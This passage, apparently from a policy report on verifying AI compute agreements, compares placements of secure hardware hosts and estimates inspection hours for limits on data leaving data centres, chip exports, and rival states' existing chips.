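Some of this work would be needed even if the secure host weren't in the package. Any verifier who wants to rule out undeclared chips needs to know how many chips the factories produce. A replacement network card may even need more protection in transit than a host in the package, because parts added after manufacture give an attacker another opportunity, as Petrie and Aarne point out.

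The years-long wait for new chips to replace old ones is the part of the effort that extra spending can reduce least. If an agreement has to cover the next three years, putting the secure host in the chip package saves no inspection hours on chips that don't already have a suitable host.

### A limit on data leaving the building

Now suppose the agreement only limits how much data may leave the building. The chips inside can then run any firmware and connect in any way. This limit might be enough to keep a state from secretly moving a trained model elsewhere.

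Inspectors no longer have to spend two hours on each rack. They still need 200 hours for the boundary, and perhaps another 100 to look for radio transmitters and other hidden equipment inside, for a total of 300 hours. That is about a tenth of the time needed for the broader claim with the same host. If the interior search took ten minutes per rack instead, the total would be about 430 hours. The interior search would have to take almost an hour per rack for this claim to require as much work as the broader one does with hosts on the NICs.

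A host in the package cannot verify this claim on its own. Training runs regularly save copies of the model to storage servers in the same building. The host can record that its chip sent data to a storage server, but not where the server sent it afterwards. Inspectors would still have to check the boundary, so the 149 hours spent on chips would be added to the 300. Hosts on the accelerators' NICs have the same limitation.

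Placing the secure host farther from the accelerator therefore adds effort only when the evidence is at the accelerator. Here the evidence is at the outgoing cables, so of the possible hosts, the gateway has the fewest parts between itself and what it has to measure.

Checking at the edge loses much of this advantage if the limit applies to small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart think states could limit bandwidth around such groups with minor changes to existing technology. The verifier would need physical access and monitoring, but no access to the prover's code. With one rack per group, the declared building has 1,389 boundaries instead of one. Checking them takes 1,389 hours at an assumed hour each, close to the NIC total for the broader claim. The verifier does get evidence against a large training run inside the building, which a single gateway at the edge can't provide.

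### Choosing a position and a mix of methods

A verifier could decide in this order:

1. Write down the claim and work out where a violation would leave evidence. Altered firmware leaves it on the chip, while a model smuggled out of the building leaves it at the boundary.
2. Find out which hosts the installed hardware can support, and by when.
3. Rule out any host whose maker one side can't accept. Rivals may have to move outward from the chip until they reach a device that both can examine.
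4. For the positions that remain, estimate the hours for every building over the life of the agreement, including repairs, and add the cost of design and audits.
5. Use inspections and human sources to cover what the chosen host can't measure.

A **domestic regulator** should usually start with the root of trust already in the GPUs, because it can probably accept NVIDIA as the maker and has legal powers over the companies it checks. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study says some of the tools for international verification would be overkill domestically, because companies are usually less adversarial and less willing to break the law. Petrie and Aarne think software in a CPU's trusted execution environment may be secure enough for domestic rules, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it.

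The regulator would combine daily attestation with random visits. Two inspectors could examine the sample of 298 in about nine working days. This wouldn't give the full assurance of the package position, because today's GPUs don't encrypt and approve every link between racks. The inspectors should therefore also trace some cables. Checking the results against cloud companies' billing records takes little extra work. Ansari rates these records as usable now, since providers already record chip-hours, accelerator types and network layout, but they don't cover companies that run their own chips. Protection for whistleblowers would also help.

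An **export authority** checks a different claim, that the chips are in a permitted country and that a permitted customer has them. It has little use for a host at the edge of a foreign data centre, and the connections between chips matter less. The GPU's own key is again the best starting point, combined with timed replies and a register of owners. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests and timed replies high for effectiveness, checks on customers' identity and ownership medium, and export documents low because companies can forge them. All of these could be in place within about a year.

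They suggest starting return requests in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The authority could then save its own inspectors for large or suspicious shipments.

**Rival states with existing chips** have the hardest choice, because they can't add hosts to those chips and may not trust the keys already in them. They should probably begin with inspectors, cameras and gateways, and agree on the narrower limit on outgoing data before attempting the broader claim. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

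As gateways become available, the states could add them around racks, and then add hosts on network cards. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of retrofitted guarantee processor in less than two years. Until then, states would rely heavily on people. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which need relatively little preparation. How well whistleblower programmes and interviews work depends on how many people take part in the cheating and how loyal they are, and an authoritarian state may be good at keeping accomplices quiet.

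Rival states could still pursue a host in the package for later generations of chips. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, and a host in the package would save more of inspectors' time with each additional building. But the work would have to start soon. Ansari warns that developing and deploying on-chip methods may take about as long as chip manufacturing stays concentrated in a few companies, and that once it spreads, getting the same host into every new chip will be much harder.
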